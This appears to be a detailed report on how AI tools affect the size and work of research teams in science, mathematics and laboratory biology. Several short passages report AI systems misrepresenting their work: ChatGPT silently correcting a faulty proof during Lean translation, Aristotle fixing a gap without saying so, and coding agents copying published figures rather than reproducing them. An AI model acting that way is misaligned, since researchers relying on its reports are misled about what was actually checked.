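While individual scientists did well, AI research as a whole covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues mapped papers by subject with the same kind of software as Matsui. They repeatedly drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from each field, and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many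 people were working on a popular problem without building on each other's results. AI papers also scored lower on the disruption index, despite their smaller teams.

AI does not always narrow the range of topics that researchers study. Hill and Stein found that, after AlphaFold, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins whose structure was already known. AlphaFold supplied information where there had been little, and researchers moved towards the neglected proteins.

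### How much of this AI is older machine learning

Very little of the *Nature* study's evidence on team size concerns LLMs. Hao and colleagues divide the study period into three eras: traditional machine learning up to 2014, deep learning from 2015 to 2022, and generative AI from 2023. Only 12% of all papers date from the generative AI era, although AI papers are more concentrated in recent years.

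Across the period, the most common methods included support vector machines, an older technique for sorting data into classes; principal component analysis, which summarises many measurements in a few numbers; and convolutional neural networks, which are widely used on images. LLMs ranked sixth among the methods named in AI papers in 2023, fourth in 2024 and third in 2025, behind convolutional networks and support vector machines.

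Hao and colleagues repeated their citation and topic analyses using only papers from the generative era and got similar results, but they did not repeat the team size analysis. The 19% difference is therefore an average over several decades of quite different technologies, and it could be larger, smaller or absent for LLMs.

The study also misses AI use that isn't mentioned in a paper's title or abstract. A chemist who asks ChatGPT to write the analysis code will usually count as not using AI. As this becomes more common, the comparison group will include more people who use AI as an assistant, making the study less informative about whether such help replaces coauthors.

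### Ready-made generative AI

LLMs may differ from earlier AI because researchers can use them without knowing how to build them. *This Time Is Different* (2026) compares three waves of AI (deep learning, natural language processing and generative AI) in 4.8 million publications from 1950 to 2024. It identifies AI papers by searching titles and abstracts for technical terms. It then divides most of the generative AI papers into those that name a ready-made tool, such as ChatGPT, and those that name an underlying technique, such as self-attention.

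| | Papers | Average authors | Share with a computer scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI tools | 16,674 | 3.05 | 19.8% |
| Generative AI algorithms | 84,367 | 4.32 | 37.6% |
| Deep learning | | | 37.4% |
| Natural language processing | | | 47.4% |

A computer scientist here means an author with a computer science affiliation. The lower share for tools fits the idea that a specialist's knowledge now comes with the software, as it did with the Kinect sensor. It also shows why the effect of using AI as a method depends on the kind of AI. A historian with 50,000 letters to classify might once have needed a partner to build a classifier, but can now give the letters to an LLM.

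The evidence for smaller teams is weaker than the study's abstract implies. The abstract links generative AI in general with smaller teams, but the result comes from tools, which account for only 15% of the generative AI papers. Differences between fields could also explain the result, because tools led the spread of generative AI in the social sciences, while algorithms were more common in the natural sciences, engineering and computer science. For example, imagine that AI had no effect on team size, and that science papers always had five authors and humanities papers always had two. If 77% of the algorithm papers and 35% of the tool papers were in science, they would average 4.3 and 3.05 authors respectively, almost exactly the observed figures.

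*This Time Is Different* partly accounts for differences between fields by comparing the median number of authors within each one. It says in its discussion that the median for tools is smaller in every field, but in its results it reports only "weakly fewer" authors, which means fewer or the same number. Differences between fields could therefore still explain much of the gap of 1.27 authors.

Many papers that name ChatGPT are about ChatGPT. One person can write an essay on cheating with chatbots without using one, while a large laboratory that uses ChatGPT every day may never mention it in an abstract. Identifying AI use by looking for tool names in abstracts could therefore make the teams that use AI look smaller than they are.

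AI researchers know these tools better than almost anyone, yet their teams have grown. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) reports that the average number of authors per paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence category rose from 4.38 in 2021 to 5.55 in 2025. It rose from 3.84 to 4.77 on papers only from universities, and from 4.63 to 7.73 on papers only from companies. These teams might have grown even faster without AI, since work on large models increasingly needs expensive computing and many kinds of expertise, but easy access to AI has not been enough to make them smaller.

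### How the three results can all be true

The three studies count different people and compare them with different groups.

| Study | People counted | Main kind of AI | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseinioun and colleagues | Teams in grant proposals | AI that a project plans to use | Proposals without AI |
| Hao and colleagues | Authors of natural science papers | Mostly older machine learning | Papers without AI |
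| *This Time Is Different* | Authors of papers in all fields | Ready-made generative tools | Papers on generative algorithms |

Fourie recognised that projects with more staff do not necessarily produce papers with more authors. Suppose that a project without AI has six members, who all sign both of its papers. A project with AI has nine members, who divide the data collection, software and clinical testing among themselves and publish three papers with five authors each. The AI project has 50% more people, but its papers each have one fewer author. AI proposals cover a broader range of tasks, which makes teams more likely to divide their work in this way.

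Planned staff and listed authors also differ for reasons unrelated to AI. A proposal may include a programmer whom the project never hires, or who does the work but is only acknowledged in the paper. A paper may also list a colleague paid from another grant. It is hard to know how much of the disagreement these differences explain without author counts for the papers that came out of the proposals.

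Team size also depends on the type of AI. Training a new model usually takes skills that a biology group lacks, which favours larger teams. Running an established statistical method or asking an LLM to sort documents takes much less specialist skill. A study that combines these uses will find larger or smaller teams depending on which use is more common in its sample.

Team size may also influence who adopts AI, and which kind. A well-funded group that already includes a programmer can more easily propose a machine learning project, while a researcher with no money for a partner has more reason to try ChatGPT. Their team sizes would have differed even if AI had changed nothing. Hao and colleagues' matched comparison reduces this problem for output and citations, but none of the three studies tracks the same researchers' teams before and after they adopt AI.

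## Experiments comparing people alone, people in teams and people with AI

In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who gets AI, which lets them separate its effect from differences between the people who use it and those who don't. Ambitious people are equally likely to be in either group, so any difference in results comes from AI or from chance. Both groups also work at the same time, so outside events such as the pandemic affect them equally.

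If the experimenters also decide at random who works alone and who works in a pair, they can measure what a human partner is worth. Let Q be the average quality of the work:

partner's value without AI = Q(two people) − Q(one person)

partner's value with AI = Q(two people with AI) − Q(one person with AI)

The second value should be smaller if AI substitutes for teammates and larger if people use AI better together. Publication records can't provide either value, because researchers choose their partners and nobody can observe the paper they would have written alone.

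### One person with AI and two people without it

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, describe an experiment at Procter & Gamble, a large maker of consumer goods. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees each spent a day in an online workshop on a real problem from their own part of the business, such as baby care or oral care. They had to propose, for example, a new product or new packaging. Some worked alone, and the others worked in pairs, with one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. About half of the individuals and half of the pairs had a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and an hour's training in using it.

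Experts in business and technology graded the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or whether the writers had used AI. Each proposal received more than three grades on average.

| | Proposals | Average quality (standard deviations above one person without AI) | Share in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people without AI | 115 | 0.245 | 9.5% |
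| One person with AI | 155 | 0.373 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.392 | 15.0% |

People working alone with AI did at least as well as pairs without it. Their grades were about 9.6% (0.373 standard deviations) higher than those of people working alone without AI.

Having a partner raised average quality by 0.245 without AI and by 0.019 with it. This fall is consistent with the substitution view, but it is imprecisely estimated. The published standard errors imply a 95% interval for the change from a fall of 0.55 to a rise of 0.10. The experiment therefore gives clear evidence that AI helped people who worked alone, but much weaker evidence that it made a partner redundant. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the gain for people working alone came from AI doing what a partner would have done. They call this figure indicative, and it depends on the same uncertain change.

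Pairs with AI produced the largest share of top-rated proposals. Adding a partner raised that share by 3.7 percentage points without AI and 7.3 with it, whereas for average quality a partner helped more without AI. The difference between the 3.7- and 7.3-point gains could easily be due to chance. A pair also takes up two people's time. If two people had worked separately with AI, the chance that at least one of them wrote a top-rated proposal would have been 1 − 0.923², or 14.8%, almost the same as for a pair with AI. A company that can recognise the better of two proposals may therefore gain little by having the two people work together.

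### Technical and commercial staff

The graders also judged how technical each proposal was. Among people working alone without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. This difference disappeared among those working alone with AI. Pairs without AI usually produced proposals that were mainly technical or mainly commercial, perhaps because one member dominated, while pairs with AI produced more proposals in between.

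A partner seems to have helped mainly by bringing experience. Among employees who did not regularly develop products, working with another such employee raised quality by only 0.02 standard deviations, while using AI raised it by 0.32. Working with a partner raised quality by 0.31 when at least one of the two regularly developed products. These groups are smaller, so the figures are rough.

AI users may not have learned much about the other side of the business. GPT-4 wrote more than three quarters of the sentences in many of their proposals, which may be why engineers' and marketers' proposals were similar. AI-assisted proposals also resembled one another more in content than proposals written without AI. They were more than twice as long, but length probably doesn't explain the gain in quality, because graders did not give longer proposals better grades among people without AI.

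People with AI were worse at choosing between their own ideas. Everyone first listed five ideas and then developed one. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. Picking at random would have given 20%. The ideas AI users chose were still better on average, because all of their ideas were better. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI's feedback on ideas is too positive, or that people understand an idea less well if they did not work it out themselves. Some participants may not have asked AI which idea to choose.

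### From a one-day workshop to years of research

The workshop covered only the first step in developing a product. Nobody built or tested anything, and the graders found no clear difference between the four conditions in how feasible the proposals were. Research often runs into trouble later, as Kirgis and colleagues' AI agents did when their first hypotheses failed. A one-day workshop can't show how much a partner helps at that point.

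Most of the pairs had not worked together before, and they met only online. Coauthors who have known each other for years may use each other's strengths better and disagree more openly, so a partner could help more in research than at the workshop. But long projects also take more effort to coordinate. Procter & Gamble's executives told the researchers that even finding time for the two departments to meet was difficult, and the workshop removed that obstacle by setting aside a day.

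The task may also have been easier for AI than research would be. GPT-4 had probably learned a lot about toothpaste and razors from public text, whereas a scientist may need a partner who knows an unusual instrument or an unpublished dataset. The similarity of AI-assisted proposals also matters more in research, because a scientific field benefits when its members try different things, while a company may need only one good product. But AI has improved greatly since 2024, and the participants had little practice with it, so one person with AI would probably do better now. Whether this would further reduce a partner's value depends on how much pairs would also improve.

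The experiment measured what a partner added, but it could not show whether people with AI would stop looking for partners, because the experimenters decided who worked in a pair. Researchers also take on coauthors who have equipment, data or grants, none of which mattered at the workshop. Procter & Gamble also had an interest in the outcome. Four of its employees are among the authors, and it gave money to the Harvard institute where several of the others work.

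### The AI Replication Games

The AI Replication Games tested researchers on a task from their own work, checking published social science. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, report on seven events held between February and November 2024, which they first described in a 2025 working paper. They randomly divided 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, into 103 teams of about three. The participants' reward was authorship of the paper, whatever their results, so it has more than 200 authors.

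Each team received a published article with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, find errors in the code or data, and propose two robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a result holds under different analytical choices). Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and could not read the article, code or data themselves. The main models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

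| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Ran two good robustness checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

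ChatGPT gave the AI-assisted teams no measurable advantage. In later discussion groups, members of these teams said ChatGPT had sped up their work, but they took about as long as the human-only teams to reproduce the results. Much of the evidence about scientists' use of AI relies on self-reported time savings, which may therefore be too high.

AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors, those that could affect an article's conclusions, as human-only teams. One explanation is that people read code less carefully when they expect ChatGPT to notice problems. But among AI-assisted teams, those that used ChatGPT less found fewer errors, although this difference could be due to chance. The advantage of human-only teams was also uneven, with those that worked in the statistical package Stata finding more major errors than any other group. If AI makes people less alert, a project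 may need one person who checks the code without it.

The low scores of the AI-led teams mostly reflect what ChatGPT could do in 2024, since their members could not read the code themselves. Brodeur and colleagues consider the 37% a lower bound for AI working largely by itself. The games tested what AI added to a group, and for most tasks it added nothing. Because every condition had teams of about three, the games can't show whether one researcher with AI could replace a team.

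### Newer agents on similar tasks

No rerun of the games seems to have compared newer models with human teams. The closest test is *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, in which agents worked alone on 54 papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, reproduced all the tested results for 78% of the papers, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, did so for 36%. The papers were different from those in the games, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the human teams' 94%, but Claude Code's result suggests that AI-led teams would do far better today.

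The same test showed a risk in letting an agent check a paper. When given only the data and code, both agents always recognised the ten results that nobody could reproduce because materials were missing. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these results fell to 63%, because the agents tended to copy the published number. A researcher relying on such a check could wrongly believe that an agent had reproduced a result it had copied.

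Newer AI can also search for errors on a scale no human team could match. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an LLM on the data and code of 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 articles (78%) and developed a new extension of the analysis for 923. Many of the discrepancies may be trivial, and the study had no human comparison group. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents that wrote papers and reviewed one another's work for twelve weeks. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code, but had few new ideas.

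All of these tests are easier than checking a whole project. The organisers of the games had chosen results they could reproduce themselves. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports a broader check of 64 psychology articles, in which human teams could fully reproduce 58% from the original authors' final dataset but only 28% from the raw data. The difficult part was working out how the original authors had cleaned the data and whom they had excluded. An outsider has to reconstruct these decisions, with or without AI, whereas a coauthor who prepared the data already knows them.

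### AI comments on 31,000 preprints

Coauthors also comment on drafts, and AI can do this for almost anyone. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, randomly divided 31,020 arXiv preprints from the first half of 2024 into two groups. They emailed authors in one group a link to AI-generated comments on their paper and sent the others nothing. Over the next month, authors posted 0.044 revised versions per paper in the first group and 0.039 in the second. The first group's rate was 12.55% higher, but the difference amounts to only about one extra revision for every 200 papers.

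The email may have prompted some authors to revise simply by reminding them of the paper. The effect was clear only among authors outside English-speaking countries and among those early in their careers, who may have fewer colleagues to ask for comments.

Despite its title, the experiment provides little evidence about collaboration. It did not compare AI comments with a colleague's, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether authors who received AI comments later worked with fewer people. They could still do so, because they collected the papers that both groups posted over the following year. However, a single email is unlikely to have changed anyone's choice of coauthors.

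### Which parts of a partner's role AI filled

At Procter & Gamble, AI did much of what a partner from another department would have done, supplying unfamiliar knowledge and helping people think of better ideas. It may also have provided some of the encouragement, since people working alone with AI reported a larger rise in enthusiasm and energy over the day than pairs without it, though the novelty may wear off during a research project.

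AI was a poorer replacement for a colleague who questions the work. People with AI were less likely to choose their best idea, and researchers with AI found fewer serious errors, although both groups were free to use their own judgement. Newer agents can find many errors themselves when they have code to run, so AI may take over this part of a coauthor's job next. Deciding that an idea is not worth pursuing is harder to automate.

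A researcher who works alone with AI may therefore need a critic more than a second source of ideas. Because a critic need not be listed as an author, solo papers could become more common even if their authors still rely on other people's judgement.

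## Mathematics: small groups directing AI, and large groups sharing proofs

Mathematicians need no laboratory, and a computer can check their results, so AI should replace collaborators in mathematics before it does in most other fields. Fourie expects teams in algebra and theoretical computer science to stop growing in 2027 or 2028, and the share of solo papers in mathematics on arXiv has already risen sharply. But the software that checks an AI's proofs for one person can also check proofs shared among dozens of strangers, so they can rely on one another's work and larger groups become easier to run.

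### What a proof checker does

A mathematician who wants to use someone else's proof normally has to read it or trust the author and the journal's referees. A proof checker can do much of this checking instead. Lean, the best-known one, is a language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Its kernel, a small program, confirms that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Lean's shared library, Mathlib, which covers much of an undergraduate degree and a good deal of graduate mathematics, so contributors can build on thousands of existing results.

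Lean applies the same test whether a professor, a hobbyist or an AI wrote the proof. This matters because AI produces many arguments that only look right. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind test in which 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions to open problems were "meaningfully correct", so an expert would have to read about 15 to find a correct one.

People still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant to prove. They also can't assume that a written proof is right just because Lean has accepted a translation of it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)². When they asked ChatGPT to translate the proof into Lean, it returned a valid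 proof with the correct factors, so Lean's check confirmed the theorem but not the written proof.

Such corrections are sometimes useful. In *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), the human authors found a gap in ChatGPT's draft after Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, had formalised it. When they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had repaired the gap without reporting it.

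### Erdős problem 728

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. Problem 728 is to find how large the gap a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. For example, if n is 20 and b is 10, a can be 11, which gives a gap of 1, but it cannot be 12.

In January 2026, AI proved that the gap can grow in proportion to the logarithm of n, even when a and b are both well below n. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, explains the argument. Set n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that the gap is k. The question is then whether one binomial coefficient divides another:

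C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m)

The proof checks this one prime at a time. By a known theorem, the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries in adding m to itself in base p. In the example above, m is 10, which is 101 in base 3. Adding 101 to itself gives 202 without a carry, so 3 does not divide C(20, 10). A gap of 2 would require that factor of 3, so a cannot be 12.

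A suitable m must therefore produce many carries for every small prime, and none of the k numbers after m can be divisible by an unusually high power of such a prime. The proof counts the numbers between M and 2M that break either condition. For large M, they are too few to fill the range, so at least one suitable m remains.

AI found and formalised this proof, but people did a good deal around it.

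| Person | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, with his friend Liam Price | Put the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro; Barreto ran Aristotle |
| KoishiChan, a forum user | Searched for an earlier solution and found none |
| Boris Alexeev | Ran Aristotle again to simplify the proof |
| Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles | Suggested further ideas, found related literature and vouched that the AI had worked autonomously |
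| Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer | Turned the Lean proof into a readable paper with ChatGPT's help |
| Carl Pomerance, a number theorist | Extended his own earlier work to a similar, slightly stronger result |

People also had to decide how to interpret the problem. The wording on the website was vague, and the first AI proof, on 4 January, covered only one interpretation. Forum members agreed that Erdős had probably meant something else and called the proof a partial result. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument, and Aristotle completed the formal proof two days after the first.

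The paper counts as a solo paper because it has one author, but the table lists seven people who worked on the problem, more than on most mathematics papers. AI contributed the central idea, as a coauthor might have, and the remaining work drew in people who might never have collaborated otherwise. The central idea was fairly close to existing mathematics. Pomerance had used a similar strategy in 2015, and for his new note he needed a lemma identical to one in the AI's proof.

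### A public ledger and its contributors

Tao keeps a public record of what AI has contributed to each Erdős problem and whether a formal proof exists. In January 2026, he saw a trade-off in it: AI worked alone on problems with short, standard solutions, while harder or more original results needed more human work. The trade-off held only until 20 May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) quotes the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers as saying he would have recommended the resulting paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

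The record also depends on people who know the literature. On Christmas Day 2025, Barreto announced that AI had solved problem 333, but a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. Liu notes that problem 397 turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese competition.

Bloom's website has led to some unlikely collaborations. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company, posted an argument there in November 2025. Tao thought he had found a flaw, but van Doorn persuaded him the argument was right. Price, who dropped out of university, told Quanta Magazine that he can't verify the proofs he gets from AI. Barreto helped him find mathematicians who could, and Price and Barreto are now coauthors with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford and others on a paper about problem 1196. In Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's terms, AI opened part of mathematics to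 people without the usual training, who then needed trained partners.

Other people work without such partners. Bloom says that many users now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI has written and checked and that no human has read. Some experts have also stopped working on Erdős problems, including Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of them but now sees "no point anymore". AI may thus bring amateurs into a subject while leaving fewer professionals to work with them.

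### Navier–Stokes with 10,000 agents or two mathematicians

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions chosen in 2000, is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call this blowup. In one version of the official problem, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The Euler equations describe the simpler case of a fluid without friction.

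Between September and November 2026, two groups used AI to prove blowup in several of these cases, all with Lean proofs.

| Result | Human authors listed | Use of AI | Written proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler with an outside force, September | Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge | Several LLMs, over about a year | Rushed; Buckmaster called it "AI slop" |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force, September | None; the author is "OpenAI" | About 10,000 agents, for 88 hours | About 165 pages |
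| Euler without a force, November | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu | Heavy assistance | Readable |
| Navier–Stokes without a force, November | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Heavy assistance | Readable in principle, but still needs work |

Buckmaster is a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge works at Anthropic. They describe their work as a personal collaboration without their employers' involvement.

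OpenAI's agents found their own proof, but people decided which problems they worked on. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff assigned the agents to all the open Millennium problems and a few easier ones. Nearly 100 agents proved blowup for the Euler equations without a force in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof, and used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to pass the best ideas between groups. In a mathematics department, the head of a very large research group would do this work. The announcement does not give the number of employees involved.

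Most of the coordination took place between machines. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, or about 270 each. The computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, so few universities could afford this kind of team. But groups of agents can be useful on a smaller scale. Liu, who helped develop several such systems, reports that one called Danus solved a problem in combinatorics in about five days, after GPT-5.5 Pro alone had failed. Danus organises its agents like a research group, with students, an administrator and an outside expert.

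Buckmaster and Alpöge themselves chose to use a method by Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. As Tao (2026) explains, this method repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow. The existing flow amplifies each correction until the correction dominates, and then the next one is added. By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used the method to prove blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a rough outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge used LLMs to make the force smooth. After nearly a year of slow progress, they had a proof on 15 August 2026 and verified it in Lean a week later.

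For the Navier–Stokes equations without a force, they used an approach that specialists already expected to work. According to *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), they used a computer to find an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies nearby. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had worked on it with Claude and had no human coauthor.

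These results show that two or three people can now do work that might have taken many specialists years. They are weaker evidence that AI made teams smaller, because pairs were already common in this area. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, for example, developed the central method as a pair, without AI.

### Who should get the credit

OpenAI began its effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It later learned that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had in fact proved blowup for the Euler equations with a force. They had been preparing a more readable paper but published early, on 7 September, because word of their progress had reached OpenAI. OpenAI announced its own proof about 12 hours later.

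Buckmaster had put drafts of the work into Codex, and he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on them. He says he doesn't know whether it had, and he accuses nobody. He was suspicious partly because OpenAI had proved the version with a smooth force, a route that he says almost nobody else was pursuing. He thinks an AI would be unlikely to choose that route within days from the problem statement alone.

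OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. OpenAI says it offered to show them all the prompts it had used. It acknowledges that they were first to solve the Euler problem with a force, but says the proofs differ significantly. Its staff had given the versions with and without a force to separate groups of agents, which offers an innocent explanation for the route OpenAI took.

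Both groups owe a lot to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls them the heroes of the story, and the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says OpenAI's solution follows a closely related strategy. Neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa is an author of the September proofs. Someone who takes up a colleague's unfinished programme would often invite that colleague to join, especially if they got stuck, but with an LLM they may get past the difficulty without the colleague's help.

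Even if OpenAI's model learned nothing from Buckmaster's drafts, the rumour was valuable because it suggested that such problems could now be solved. A coauthor who shares the credit has good reason to keep unfinished work secret, whereas the company behind an AI tool may be a competitor. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) therefore asks whether researchers can safely use such tools on unpublished discoveries. If they decide they can't, some may prefer human partners or AI that runs on their own computers.

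### The Equational Theories Project

Lean can also help a large group work together. Tao started the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to see how a large number of people, most of whom had never met, could divide up one mathematical problem. The problem concerned laws such as x · y = y · x, where the dot stands for any rule that combines two things into one. Participants set out to determine whether each of the 4,694 simplest laws, which use the dot at most four times, implies each of the others. There were 4,694 × 4,693, or 22,028,942, such questions.

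One of these questions is whether the commutative law, x · y = y · x, implies the associative law, (x · y) · z = x · (y · z). The game of rock, paper, scissors shows that it does not. Let x · y be the winning move when x is played against y, and let x · x = x. The order of the players makes no difference, so the operation is commutative. But it is not associative, because (rock · paper) · scissors = paper · scissors = scissors, while rock · (paper · scissors) = rock · scissors = rock.

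A contributor could settle a question by proving that one law implies another or by finding a counterexample of this kind. Many answers followed from others, because if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Automated provers, mostly older kinds of software than LLMs, settled many questions, and people concentrated on the difficult ones. Lean checked the contributions, so the organisers didn't have to know a newcomer or examine every line of their proof. By the time *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) appeared, more than 30 contributors had settled all 22 million questions and found several new mathematical structures.

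In Becker and Murphy's equation, Lean lowered the coordination cost, C, and so raised the best team size. But the problem was unusually easy to divide, because each question had a yes-or-no answer and a contributor could work on one without understanding the rest. A proof of blowup depends on many estimates that have to fit together, so a group can't divide it in the same way.

The project also ran before AI could do most of this work. *LeanMarathon* describes an AI system that has since formalised 258 lemmas and theorems from two research papers. In a similar project today, a proof checker would still support a large team, but that team might consist of a few organisers and many AI agents.

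### What mathematicians still need from one another

A Lean proof can establish a theorem without helping anyone understand it. Tao ranked the November results by how well people had "digested" them. The Euler proof, which had a readable paper, came first. The Riemann hypothesis came last. Its Lean proof runs to about 17 million lines, according to Liu, and has only a short explanatory note. Tao was glad that it at least had a human author who could help explain it. In September, Buckmaster had explained the main ideas of the Euler proof to Tao by telephone, which Tao called "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities".

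Explaining a proof can take more people than producing it. OpenAI's paper on unit distances listed no human author, but nine mathematicians checked and explained the result. In October, OpenAI released another 722 manuscripts without human authors, about half of them unverified. If each needed even two specialists to explain it, that would mean 1,444 assignments. AI can also help with checking, and Liu describes a system that found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. But readers still have to decide which results deserve their attention.

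That decision takes knowledge of the field. In July 2026, Alpöge used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about systems of polynomials, in three or more dimensions. Liu points out that experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which remains open. A famous problem can also lose much of its value if nobody learns from the solution. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarises a warning Tao published five days before OpenAI's announcement. In his scenario, a company's agents search for a solution in private and find one, but add almost nothing to mathematics.

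OpenAI published its proof and an account of how it used the agents, so this was not quite what Tao had feared. But OpenAI kept the model private, which the European Mathematical Society called "a major problem" while celebrating the result.

Mathematicians disagree about how much their field should use AI. Liu reports that M. Weinreich argued in August for total opposition to its use, and that others founded an Association for Human Mathematics in September. On the day in July when he received the Fields Medal, the subject's highest honour, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto announced that he was leaving for OpenAI. Alon expects many good mathematicians, perhaps most, to use AI, although it has ended his own interest in Erdős's problems.

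Van Doorn thinks current AI is clearly better at mathematics than he is. He credits it with most of the ideas in many of his recent papers, but he still simplifies and generalises its proofs because he enjoys the work. He used to struggle alone in his room, but he told Quanta Magazine that people now contact him with an idea and ask whether he wants to think about it with them.

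## Laboratory biology: projects in which AI proposed the experiments

Unlike a mathematical proof, which software can check, a claim that a drug kills cancer cells has to be tested by experiment. In laboratory biology, AI can take over the reading, some of the thinking and much of the analysis, but people still run most of the experiments. Three systems described in *Nature* divide the work this way: the Virtual Lab, from Stanford University and the research institute Biohub; Google's Co-Scientist; and Robin, from the San Francisco organisation FutureHouse. Each is a group of LLM agents that play the parts of scientific colleagues.

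| | Virtual Lab | Co-Scientist | Robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in *Nature* | July 2025 | May 2026 | May 2026 |
| Human authors | 5 | 51 | 10 (preprint) |
| What the AI proposed | Proteins that bind to the COVID-19 virus | Drugs for leukaemia and liver scarring; how bacteria exchange DNA | Drugs for a common cause of blindness |
| What people tested | The proteins | Drugs on human cells | Drugs on human retinal cells |

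### The Virtual Lab's agents and Pak's laboratory

The preprint *The Virtual Lab* describes a system of the same name that resembles a university research group. An LLM "principal investigator" leads agents with different specialities, including a chemist, a computer scientist and a critic. The agents discuss the project in team meetings and carry out particular tasks in individual meetings, while a human researcher gives general feedback.

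Swanson, Wu and colleagues used the Virtual Lab, a team of AI agents, to design nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, that would bind to recent variants of SARS-CoV-2 (*The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, 2025). The agents combined three existing protein-modelling programs and produced 92 designs. According to Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job done quickly*, this work took a few days, and two of the designs looked especially promising when John Pak's laboratory at Biohub tested them.

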